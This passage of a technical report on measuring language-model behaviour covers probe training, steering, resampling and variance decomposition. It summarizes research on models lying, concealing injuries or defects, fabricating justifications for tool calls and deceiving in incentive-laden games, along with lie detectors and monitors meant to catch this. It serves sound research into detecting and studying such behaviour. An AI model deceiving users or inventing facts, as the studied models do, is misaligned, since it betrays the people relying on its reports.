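Label errors also make some prompts look mixed when they aren't. If the model refuses a request every time and the judge errs 5% of the time, 20 samples have a 64% chance of appearing mixed, by the formula at the start of this section with e in place of p. Qwen2.5 7B had 81 prompts with mixed labels at temperature 0, and Larsen traced the mixed labels on at least 9 of them to the judge alone.

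More data can make up for random errors, but not for errors tied to wording. If a judge labels every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, even when the reply then answers in full, the difference of means will contain a component for apologies. More samples will only estimate that component more precisely. Held-out data won't reveal the problem, because the same judge labeled them and a probe that detects apologies will score well. The one-sided errors of Howard and colleagues' panel suggest that real judges' mistakes are not purely random. Hand-labeling replies whose wording doesn't match their behavior, such as blunt refusals and apologetic answers, is a useful check.

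### Perfect aliasing

Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls it perfect aliasing when two labels agree on every training example. In his data, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B never lied when instructed to be honest and always lied when instructed to deceive. The labels "was told to lie" and "lied" were therefore identical, and no analysis of those data alone could show which one a probe had learned.

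The game with allies and rivals shows how this can mislead. The task calls for the true bit with allies and the opposite bit with rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on ally trials only, using a Gemma model that lied to rivals every time. On rival trials, the probe's average AUROC at the last layer was 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the answer the task called for. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, recovered the true bit perfectly, so the information was still there, although the first probe's 0.006 could suggest that the model had stopped representing it. The second probe also had more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

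Splitting samples from the same prompt by outcome can separate "was told to lie" from "lied", but only if the model sometimes disobeys. If a model follows an instruction to lie 99% of the time, a researcher needs about 2,500 samples to get 25 honest replies.

Splitting samples by outcome can introduce a confound. If the secret bit in a prompt is 1, every lie about it is "0", so "lied" and "wrote 0" coincide in all samples of that prompt. Using equal numbers of prompts with each bit value removes this correlation across prompts. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 on every trial, so that the deceptive answer had no fixed token.

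### A study of models' own lies

A dataset of lies that models produced themselves can still have these problems. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, mostly by putting the models under some kind of pressure. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

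In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, the lies and the truths came from different prompts. In one setting, the model answers a question about password cracking honestly when the user asks only that question, and dishonestly when the user first announces a plan to get into their boss's email. A detector can do well on such data by recognizing the announcement. The detectors transferred better between types of lie that were similar on the surface, which is consistent with their relying on such cues. The researchers did not train detectors on same-prompt splits, so their results don't show whether those detectors would generalize better.

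Their labels were also hard to get right. The first version used simple signals, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. Many supposed cases of sycophancy were probably random variation. Suppose a model gives the user's preferred answer 30% of the time whether or not the user states a preference. If we sample once without the preference stated and once with it, the model will appear to switch to the user's view in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of cases. Sampling both prompts many times would show a rate of about 30% for each.

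### Pairing and dividing the data

Merrill and Srivastava's method of keeping one sample of each outcome per prompt balances the groups but discards the other samples. An alternative that uses all the data is to compute the difference within each of the m prompts and then average:

v = (1/m) Σᵢ (μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ)

Here μ₁ᵢ and μ₀ᵢ are the average activations for the two outcomes on prompt i. Every prompt counts equally, as every question does in *ROAST* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Pooling the samples first would give more influence to prompts with many samples of the rarer outcome and would reintroduce differences in topic.

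Equal weighting makes the result noisier. The difference from a prompt with one lie and 19 honest replies has about five times the variance of the difference from a prompt with ten of each. Requiring at least three samples of each outcome reduces the noise, but it selects even more strongly for borderline prompts.

All samples of a prompt must go in the same set, either training or test. Suppose half the prompts have a propensity of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A probe that only identifies which training prompt a sample came from can reach an AUROC of 0.9 on new samples of those prompts, but only 0.5 on new prompts. Keeping equal numbers of each outcome for each prompt removes this shortcut but leaves others. For example, the answers to a request for a song's lyrics all quote the same song, so a probe can learn to detect the song.

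Jayabahu trained probes to identify which of two instructions a model had received. The AUROC was 0.989 to 1.000 when training and test data shared episodes of the game. It was 0.66 to 0.95 with new episodes and new instruction wordings, though part of the drop may come from a smaller training set. Paraphrases of one prompt therefore also belong on the same side of the train/test split. Choosing a layer or steering strength requires a third set of prompts, because choosing the one that works best on the test set inflates the result.

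Confidence intervals should treat the prompt as the unit, because 20 samples of one prompt are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about prompts in general. For example, a dataset might have 20 samples from each of 50 prompts, where half the prompts again have a refusal propensity of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A formula that treats all 1,000 samples as independent gives the average refusal rate a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the 50 prompts are a random draw from a larger population, the correct margin is about 11 points.

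The bootstrap handles this by drawing 50 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's samples, recomputing the result, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Larsen resamples prompts this way for average stability, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples that keep each item's steered and unsteered outcomes together. In the example, drawing 200 samples per prompt instead of 20 would hardly narrow the interval, while using 200 prompts instead of 50 would halve it.

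## Forecasting the outcome before the first token

With several labeled samples per prompt, a researcher can measure how predictable the outcome is before the model writes anything. The usual tool is a pre-generation probe, which predicts the outcome from the activation at the last prompt token. Some studies from 2026 report nearly perfect probes, while others report probes that barely beat guessing. Because all samples of a prompt share the same pre-generation state, a probe can at best estimate the prompt's propensity to produce the behavior.

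### What the probe learns from its labels

In the opening example, the model refuses a borderline request in 12 of 30 samples. A training set with all 30 samples contains the same activation 30 times, with label 1 in 12 cases and label 0 in 18. The probe must give all of them the same prediction q. Logistic regression minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which averages here to

loss(q) = −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

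When a prompt's propensity for the behavior is 0.4, the expected cross-entropy loss of a predicted probability q has slope −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.4. For any propensity p, the loss is lowest at q = p. Training therefore pulls the prediction toward the propensity, even though every label is 0 or 1.

If there are many prompts, one sample per prompt is enough to train a probe to forecast the probability of an outcome, but not to find out how much the outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the probe can't tell 100 requests apart, and the model refuses 40 of them when sampled once on each. The probe's best prediction for each request is a 0.4 probability of refusal. But we can't tell from these samples whether every request has that probability or the model always refuses 40 of them and never refuses the other 60.

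Training on equal numbers of each outcome distorts the predicted probabilities. If a model lies in 5% of samples, a probe trained on a balanced set will give a typical prompt a lying probability of about 0.5. Multiplying the predicted odds by the true ratio of lies to honest replies, 1 to 19, brings this back to 0.05. The ranking of prompts stays the same, so AUROC does not reveal the problem.

### Studies that find strong early signals

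The AUROCs above 0.9 for tool calls come from two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran both on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which pair user requests with tool descriptions. They describe one reasoning trace per request, labeled by whether the model went on to call a tool. Some of these outcomes are easy to forecast because the tool list in When2Call is sometimes empty, and part of BFCL pairs requests with tools that don't fit them. A probe can do well on such cases by detecting the mismatch.

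The score fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. However, the text up to that point includes the whole prompt, so the best possible forecast from it is at least as good, on average, as the best forecast from the prompt alone. The drop therefore shows only that a linear probe at a single position predicted less well. One likely reason is that the last prompt token is the same formatting token in every example, while the token 5% of the way through varies.

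A similar dip occurs even when the information a probe detects stays the same. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to identify the hinted option. For Qwen3-8B on one knowledge test, probe accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end, although the hint remained in the prompt throughout. A dip in a probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has reconsidered.

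Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly asked whether a probe could predict when a hint would change the answer. They ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, with and without hints. They counted an outcome as motivated reasoning if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint. Before the model began reasoning, nonlinear probes separated these cases from the rest with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

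These models always picked the most probable token, so each prompt had only one possible output, apart from rounding errors. A perfect forecaster would therefore have reached an AUROC of 1, and the shortfall reflects the limits of the probe and its training data. The probe also has to infer the model's answer to the prompt without the hint, because the label depends on that answer too.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report higher scores for ordinary chat models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question, at temperature 0.7 and apparently with one sample per question. They computed a difference-of-means vector from activations at the last prompt token of 500 training questions, then scored 500 new questions by the cosine between each question's activation and that vector.

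| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | AUROC before reasoning, across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | −0.2 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 9.4 | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The scores in the first two rows imply that the models' answers to the same question barely vary between samples. If half the questions lean toward yes and half lean equally strongly toward no, even a perfect forecaster can reach 0.998 only if the less common answer appears in at most 0.2% of samples. The probe also cannot be tracking only the correct answer, because the models got about 14% of the questions about acceptable actions wrong, and a probe that did so would have scored roughly 0.86. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because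 Cox and colleagues chose the best layer by its score on the test questions.

Cox and colleagues call these answers "pre-committed". The models leaned strongly toward an answer before reasoning, but later text could change it. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers. Inserting misleading reasoning instead changed between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms.

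Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, sampled the same prompts many times. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and the correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo used five system-prompt conditions, each with reasoning on and off, and drew 20 samples at temperature 0.7 and one at temperature 0 for each of the ten combinations. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of the 210 samples, recommended driving in 10, and made no recommendation in the other six.

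Across the ten combinations, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the random samples. If these rates are the true propensities, a perfect forecaster would be right 92% of the time, but its AUROC would be only about 0.74.

Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" for 10 of 16 samples that went on to recommend walking and for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. On unrelated text, its answer was "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases. The oracle's answers thus matched the model's usual recommendation better than the one in each sample, as expected if the activations represent a propensity.

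This evidence is tentative because it rests on only six samples, and the readings come from after generation began, when the outcome probability may already have changed. The result also depended heavily on the question the oracle was asked. In a check on activations that included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

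### Studies that find little foresight

Luikham found almost no signal of spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B before the response began. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs and is asked about an injury that would bring heavy fines if reported. Another model judged whether each response was deceptive. A probe on the response tokens had a balanced accuracy of 0.93, the average of its accuracy on deceptive and on honest responses. A probe on the last prompt token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.60. In one run, the last-token probe flagged 78% of the deceptive responses but also 69% of the honest ones.

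Luikham matched honest and deceptive responses within lists of similar scenarios, not within single prompts. This matching removes some of the broad differences between scenarios that make forecasting easy, which may partly explain why the score is so much lower than for tool calls. Luikham does not state the number of samples per prompt.

The task can also make forecasting hard. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the final answer from activations at each point in the reasoning, beginning with the first few generated tokens. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on their 12 tasks, and compared different problems, not repeated samples of one problem. In one task, the model determines whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Forecasts for the smaller model were right about 51% of the time until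 it had counted the last digit, and 97% of the time immediately afterward.

On general-knowledge questions, forecasts improved much earlier, but these early forecasts were usually less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not the result of reasoning the model has already done internally.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that probes found early commitment to the final answer in fewer than 5% of cases during step-by-step solutions. The main experiments again used one output per prompt, without random sampling. They also show a problem with testing commitment by editing the reasoning. When a solution ended with a line stating the answer, introducing errors into its last third lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, compared with 4 points when that line was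 absent.

If the edited reasoning states an answer, a model that changes its own answer may be copying the stated one, whether or not it had settled on an answer before reasoning. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the model that wrote their misleading reasoning not to state an answer.

### Even odds or missing computation

A pre-generation probe can score low because the outcomes are close to 50/50, or because the prompt determines the outcome but the probe cannot predict it. A nearly perfect score requires propensities close to 0 or 1.

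A control experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues suggests that the propensities in their data are close to 0 or 1. They added a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task during generation, and none of the model's decisions about tool use changed. If those runs used random sampling, as the original traces did, then every second draw gave the same decision as the first, which would be very unlikely if many propensities were near 0.5.

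In Luikham's data, by contrast, adding a random vector produced an honest answer 35% of the time on average, among prompts on which the model had fabricated an answer. Either resampling alone often gave an honest answer, or a meaningless disturbance was enough to change the outcome. Both explanations suggest that on many of these prompts the model had no strong tendency toward either outcome. If the probability of fabrication were spread evenly between 0.34 and 0.66 across prompts, even a forecaster that knew each prompt's probability would reach an AUROC of only about 0.60, the score Luikham's probe achieved.

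Cox and colleagues' low scores on the logic task may also reflect uneven stability in the models' answers. They attribute the scores to models working out the answer during the reasoning, which fits the averages across tasks. Within the logic task, though, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the most predictable answers (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable answers (0.688). The 2B model was right only 62% of the time, so on many questions it may have been about equally likely to give either answer.

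Digit counting shows that stable propensities do not guarantee a good forecast. If a model counts reliably, it gives the same answer in nearly every sample, so the propensity is close to 0 or 1. A forecast made before the first token is still no better than guessing, because the model has not yet done the calculation that determines the answer. The prompt contains all the information needed, but not in a form that a simple probe can use.

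Resampling the test prompts would distinguish these cases. If each of Luikham's scenarios were sampled 30 times, outcome frequencies around 0.5 would mean that the probe did about as well as possible, while frequencies near 0 and 1 would mean that it failed to predict outcomes that the prompt largely determines. For tool calls, resampling would show whether any prompts have mixed outcomes. If hardly any do, the high AUROC is weak evidence of how well the probe would do on the prompts that a same-prompt split can use.

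### Steering with directions taken from the prompt

Even a weak forecaster can supply an effective steering vector. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the difference of means at the last prompt token and added it both while the model processed the prompt and during generation. They report that this reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the strongest setting with reasoning on, for 100 held-out requests in each direction.

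| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The model's reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on the classification of 58 of the 62 induced tool calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and in 53 of those the model had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

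Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On When2Call, the strongest setting prevented 49% of calls with reasoning on but only 18% with it off. The vector acts on every generated token, so a longer output gives it more chances to change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects tool calls, but not that the state before generation had already determined the decision.

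Cox and colleagues added their vector only to the activations of tokens after the prompt. In every pairing of model and task, it changed more answers than orthogonal random vectors of the same length. Some steered models invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that did not follow. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may have favored one answer directly, because it was still active when the model wrote its answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, steering had almost no more effect than random vectors, even on the anachronism task, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9.

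In Luikham's study, the last prompt token was the worst place to detect spontaneous deception but the best place to derive a steering vector. A judge scored responses from 0 to 100 for deception by omission, and the average without steering was 49.7. Subtracting a vector derived from the last prompt token of the spontaneous scenarios lowered the average to 14.0. Subtracting one derived from the response tokens raised it slightly, to 55.2. Six random vectors gave averages between 44.7 and 59.9.

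These results are compatible because a direction can be useful for steering without being useful for forecasting. If moving along a direction makes deception more likely, but all the scenarios start at nearly the same point along it, a probe has little variation from which to predict the outcome, while a push along the direction still changes behavior in every scenario. Luikham also scaled the vectors to a standard length before applying them, so a tiny average difference could produce a strong push.

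High flip rates therefore do not show that a model had decided before it began to write, and judging them requires further controls.

### One state with several possible continuations

A model can prepare for several outcomes without choosing one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), for example, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, components that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

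The model ended its line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word influenced the whole line, so the model did plan ahead, but the same state also supported another ending.

The line break was the last token of the prompt, so every sample of this prompt would start from the same state. If some samples ended in "rabbit" and others in "habit", a probe at the line break would detect both words in every sample. It could estimate which ending was more likely, but random sampling during the second line would determine which one occurred. A propensity to refuse of 0.4 could similarly come from activations that support both a refusal and an answer to different degrees.

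### Forecasting the range of answers

A forecaster can predict the whole range of answers to a prompt, not just the most likely one. In *Context-Answer Metamodels* (2026), He and Jiralerspong trained networks to predict a model's activations over the answer from its activations over the prompt. They used 500,000 training prompts from real conversations and drew four answers to each from Qwen3.5-9B at temperature 1. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens to get a single vector per answer.

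Their simplest forecast of the range is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution around a predicted mean:

answer activation ~ N(μ̂, κ²γ²Σ)

One network predicts the mean μ̂ from the prompt. The researchers estimated Σ, the typical pattern of variation, by subtracting each prompt's average answer from each of its four answers and pooling the differences across all prompts. A second network predicts γ, which widens or narrows the distribution for each prompt. The constant κ adjusts the width for all prompts equally.

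He and Jiralerspong also trained a flow model, which turns random noise into simulated answer activations. When a prompt gets both refusals and answers, a flow model can in principle represent the two groups separately. A Gaussian has only one peak, which may fall between the groups, where few real samples lie.

They compared the forecasts with an energy score:

energy score = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖

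Here Y is the activation of a real answer, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalizes forecasts that lie far from the real answers. The second offsets part of that penalty for forecasts with a wide spread, so overstating certainty does not improve the score. On average, the true distribution gets the lowest score.

On 3,000 new prompts, the network for the mean explained 87% of the variance in the prompts' average answers. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed spread was 0.83 for the Gaussian and 0.69 for the flow model. Both overestimated the variance, the Gaussian by 53% and the flow model by 30%. On WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that elicit unexpected behavior, the rank correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.63, and the predicted variance was nearly twice the observed. The forecasts rank prompts by variability fairly well but overestimate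 how large it is, especially on unusual prompts.

Activations can vary widely even when every answer has the same outcome. For example, ten refusals may differ greatly in length and style. To forecast the propensity for a behavior, one can draw many simulated answers, apply a probe for that behavior to each, and average the predicted probabilities. He and Jiralerspong did this with 1,024 draws per prompt.

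Applying the probe only to the predicted mean can give a different result from averaging the probabilities it predicts. Suppose 30% of answers are refusals, which the probe scores at 4 before the final σ function, and it scores the rest at −4. Averaging the predicted probabilities gives 0.31, close to the true propensity. The average score is −1.6, which gives a probability of only 0.17. In practice, predicting more than the mean brought no consistent benefit. On WeirdChat, the network that predicts only the mean beat a probe trained directly on the prompt for all four groups of behaviors, though sometimes only slightly. The Gaussian performed about as well as that network on two groups, and the flow model's results varied.

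Prompt activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. Much of the useful information is therefore in the prompt itself, and another model can extract it, so a good forecast does not show that the model under study has formed a private plan.

### Training on resampled labels

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster on labels from repeated sampling. They ran the reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times on each prompt at temperature 0.6. For each run, the label was the fraction of the other runs that reached the same answer. A label of 0.3 means the run's answer was unusual for that prompt.

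Their Behavior Forecaster starts as a copy of the model under study, with an added output layer, and training adjusts the whole network. It reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer from one finished run and predicts how often new runs would agree with it. It is therefore not a pre-generation forecaster, but Levy and colleagues also trained versions that read less of the run:

| Input | Rank correlation with the resampled label |
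|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.35 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.32 |
| Prompt, reasoning and answer | 0.57 |

The improvement comes from the reasoning, since adding only the answer did not help. In principle, the prompt determines how often each answer occurs, but predicting those frequencies may require much of the computation done in the reasoning. A finished run shows one way that computation can go, for example whether the model found a clear solution or wavered between two.

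On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the full forecaster had a rank correlation of 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without special training, had 0.22 and 0.27. But forecasters for OLMo trained on two datasets did poorly on a third, with correlations of 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12 before further training. The forecaster apparently relies on patterns specific to each dataset, so a good score on familiar kinds of prompts may not carry over to new ones.

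Rank correlation also ignores the size of the predictions. A forecaster that predicts 0.4 for a prompt whose true risk is 0.2, and 0.8 for one whose true risk is 0.4, ranks the prompts perfectly. But an operator who stops every prompt with a predicted risk above 0.5 would wrongly stop the second one.

### Checking a forecast against resampled frequencies

A proper test compares predicted propensities with frequencies on prompts that played no part in training. The researcher records a forecast q for each prompt, draws n samples, and calculates f, the fraction with outcome 1. The frequency is itself uncertain, so even a perfect forecast will not match it exactly. An estimate of the forecast's squared error that corrects for this is

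error = average over prompts of [(q − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)]

The second term estimates how much of the squared gap comes from the limited number of samples. For the request with 12 refusals in 30 samples, f is 0.4. If the forecast was 0.5, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.008, so chance could easily explain most of the gap. The result for a single prompt is very noisy and can even be negative, so only the average over many prompts is informative.

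Calibration means that the predicted probabilities match the observed rates. Among prompts with forecasts near 0.3, for example, about 30% of the samples should have outcome 1. But a forecaster that predicts the overall average for every prompt is also calibrated, and it can't tell risky prompts from safe ones. Its squared error equals the variance of the true propensities, which makes it a natural baseline:

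skill = 1 − error / variance of the propensities

If half the prompts have a propensity of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the variance of the propensities is 0.16, and a forecaster with an error of 0.04 has a skill of 0.75. Sampling noise inflates the variance of the observed frequencies, so the researcher should subtract the average of f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from that variance as well.

Two further baselines help interpret the forecast's skill. A classifier trained only on the prompt's text shows whether activations add anything, and a probe on another model's activations shows whether the signal is specific to the model under study. If both baselines do as well as the original probe, the forecast may be useful for screening prompts, but it is not evidence of a decision inside the model.

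When a behavior is rare, most prompts will show no cases, but the researcher can still check calibration by grouping prompts with similar forecasts. If 500 prompts each have a forecast of 0.01 and get 20 samples, the 10,000 samples should contain about 100 cases, give or take 20. A count of 300 would show that the forecasts are much too low.

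## Finding where the outcome becomes likely

A forecast made before the first token can at best give the prompt's propensity. If a request has a refusal propensity of 0.4, the probability of refusal starts at 0.4 in every sample and moves to either 1 or 0 as the model writes. A researcher looking for a decision should look where the probability moves most.

Let Y be the outcome and x₁, x₂ and so on the generated tokens. The outcome probability after t of them is

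pₜ = Pr(Y = 1 | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ)

Here p₀ is the propensity. At the end of a sample, the probability equals Y.

### Estimating the probability by resampling

Resampling estimates pₜ for a finished sample as follows:

1. Cut the output after token t, and give the model the prompt and the text before the cut.
2. Generate M continuations with the same sampling settings as the original.
3. Label each completed output. The fraction with outcome 1 is the estimate p̂ₜ.
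4. Repeat at other cuts, for example after every sentence.

Generating continuations from a cut at every sentence takes a lot of compute. For a 60-sentence sample with 50 continuations per cut, it produces about as much text as 1,500 full samples.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of analysis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5. At each position, they also inserted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and drew 30 continuations from each. For one question, the correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model could write "Mia" or "Robin". After "Mia", nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara, while "Robin" led to very different answers. Some forks were less obvious, such as one in a mathematics problem where the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening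 parenthesis or the word "by".

One study analyzed about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, using about a million tokens per question. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the answers on a letter-joining task, in none on a coin-flip task, and in 7% to 43% on the other five.

### Dividing the variance among the tokens

If P(w) is the probability that the next token is w, and pₜ₊₁(w) is the outcome probability after that token, then

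pₜ = Σ P(w) pₜ₊₁(w)

Given the text so far, the expected value of pₜ₊₁ is therefore pₜ, which makes the sequence a martingale. This follows from averaging over the next token, so it holds however the model works inside. As a result, nobody can predict from the text so far whether pₜ will rise or fall on average, and a token the model is certain to write cannot change pₜ.

The martingale property also makes it possible to divide the uncertainty about the outcome among the tokens. Let dₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁ be the change at token t. The changes in a sample add up to Y − p₀. Square this sum and average over all samples of the prompt. For any two tokens s < t, the change dₛ is already fixed when the model draws token t, and the average of dₜ at that point is zero. The products dₛdₜ therefore average to zero, and only the squares remain:

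p₀(1 − p₀) = Σₜ E[dₜ²]

The left side is the variance of an outcome with probability p₀. Dividing E[dₜ²] by this variance gives the share that arises at token t. The same formula works for sentences if dₜ is the change over a whole sentence.

In the example request, 40% of replies begin with "Sorry" and 60% with "Here". The refusal rate is 0.95 after "Sorry" and 0.03 after "Here". The propensity is 0.398, so the total variance is 0.398 × 0.602, or 0.240. The first word contributes 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.398)² + 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.398)², or 0.203. It therefore accounts for 85% of the variance, and the rest of the reply accounts for 15%.

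These shares are averages over all samples of a prompt. If a researcher looks only at samples that ended in refusal, pₜ must rise from p₀ to 1, so an upward curve is not a finding. The curves can differ in whether they rise gradually or in a few jumps, and in whether the jumps come before the words that state the outcome.

### How much the reasoning determines

For a model that reasons before answering, the variance can be split in two at the end of the reasoning. Let r be the outcome probability at that point. Then

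p₀(1 − p₀) = E[(r − p₀)²] + E[r(1 − r)]

The first term is the variance due to the reasoning, and the second is the remaining variance, due to the final answer. With many prompts, the variance of p₀ between prompts adds a third term.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured something close to this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to each of four open models, sampling five passages of reasoning per request and five answers per passage. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the average standard deviation among the five scores that shared a passage of reasoning.

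Holding the reasoning fixed made the scores much less variable for many requests in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation with fixed reasoning was 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the answer. On some requests the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to about zero, which means some passages of reasoning always led to refusal and others always to compliance.

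Small groups exaggerate the fall, however. If every answer were a coin toss and the reasoning had no effect, the average standard deviation would still be about 0.49 for groups of 25 and 0.43 for groups of five. This effect is far too small to explain the falls to near zero. Standard deviations also have to be squared before they can be compared as shares, because variances add up and standard deviations don't. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 means that the reasoning accounts for three quarters of the variance, not half.

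Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome was settled, using requests for which almost all the variance came from the reasoning. For two of the models, they took 32 requests each and sampled ten continuations after each sentence. In R1-Distill Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the scores often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank more gradually.

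One prompt was a request for instructions on identity theft. When the Llama model's reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. Neither opening states a decision to comply or refuse, so the outcome became likely well before the model expressed it. The wording itself had much of this effect on another model too. Inserting the same two sentences into the reasoning of R1-Distill Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher model, gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13. A third opening transferred less well, scoring 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model.

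### Where deception becomes likely

The largest study of this kind is by Merrill and Srivastava, who applied resampling to deception in four reasoning models. They built five environments in which deception pays:

| Environment | What counts as deception |
|---|---|
| Card game | Playing cards that do not match the announced rank |
| Maze guide | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
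| Investment advisor | Recommending the product with the highest commission and the worst prospects |
| Car sales | Choosing to conceal a known defect |
| Job offer | Claiming to have a better offer elsewhere |

No prompt directly tells the model to deceive, although some come close. The maze guide's instructions, for example, give it the goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer.

The dataset has 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive samples for each model and environment, 100,000 in all, collected by sampling repeatedly from the same states. Fifty continuations were then drawn at each cut examined. The project took about six weeks on 24 GPUs and generated 91.5 billion tokens. The main text gives the sampling temperature as 0.7, but an appendix gives it as 0.5, a discrepancy that matters for reproducing the probabilities.

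To save computation, the method examines only 14 or 15 cuts per deceptive sample, out of an average of 43 to 70 sentences. A binary search first looks for the point where the estimated probability of deception exceeds 0.5. Eight more rounds then add cuts inside whichever gap between cuts shows the largest rise. Because pₜ can rise and fall several times, the binary search may find a later crossing of 0.5 and miss the first.

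A sentence is a "commitment juncture", which this report calls a fork, if it changes the estimated probability of deception by more than 0.3. The table shows how many samples had at least one fork toward their eventual outcome, and how far through the reasoning the first such fork came on average.

| Model | Deceptive samples with a fork | Position | Honest samples with a fork | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
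| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Most forks came after the middle of the reasoning. In the same model, R1-Distill Llama-8B, refusals often depended on the first sentence, so the position of a fork depends on the task as well as the model.

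Most deceptive samples from three of the four models had no fork. The probability of deception may have risen gradually in some and had little room to rise in others. If a state has a deception propensity of 0.8, the probability has a net rise of only 0.2 in a deceptive sample but a net fall of 0.8 in an honest one. A high propensity to deceive would explain why GPT-OSS-20B has few forks toward deception and many toward honesty. Reporting p₀ beside each rate would show whether this is the reason.

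### What people see at a fork

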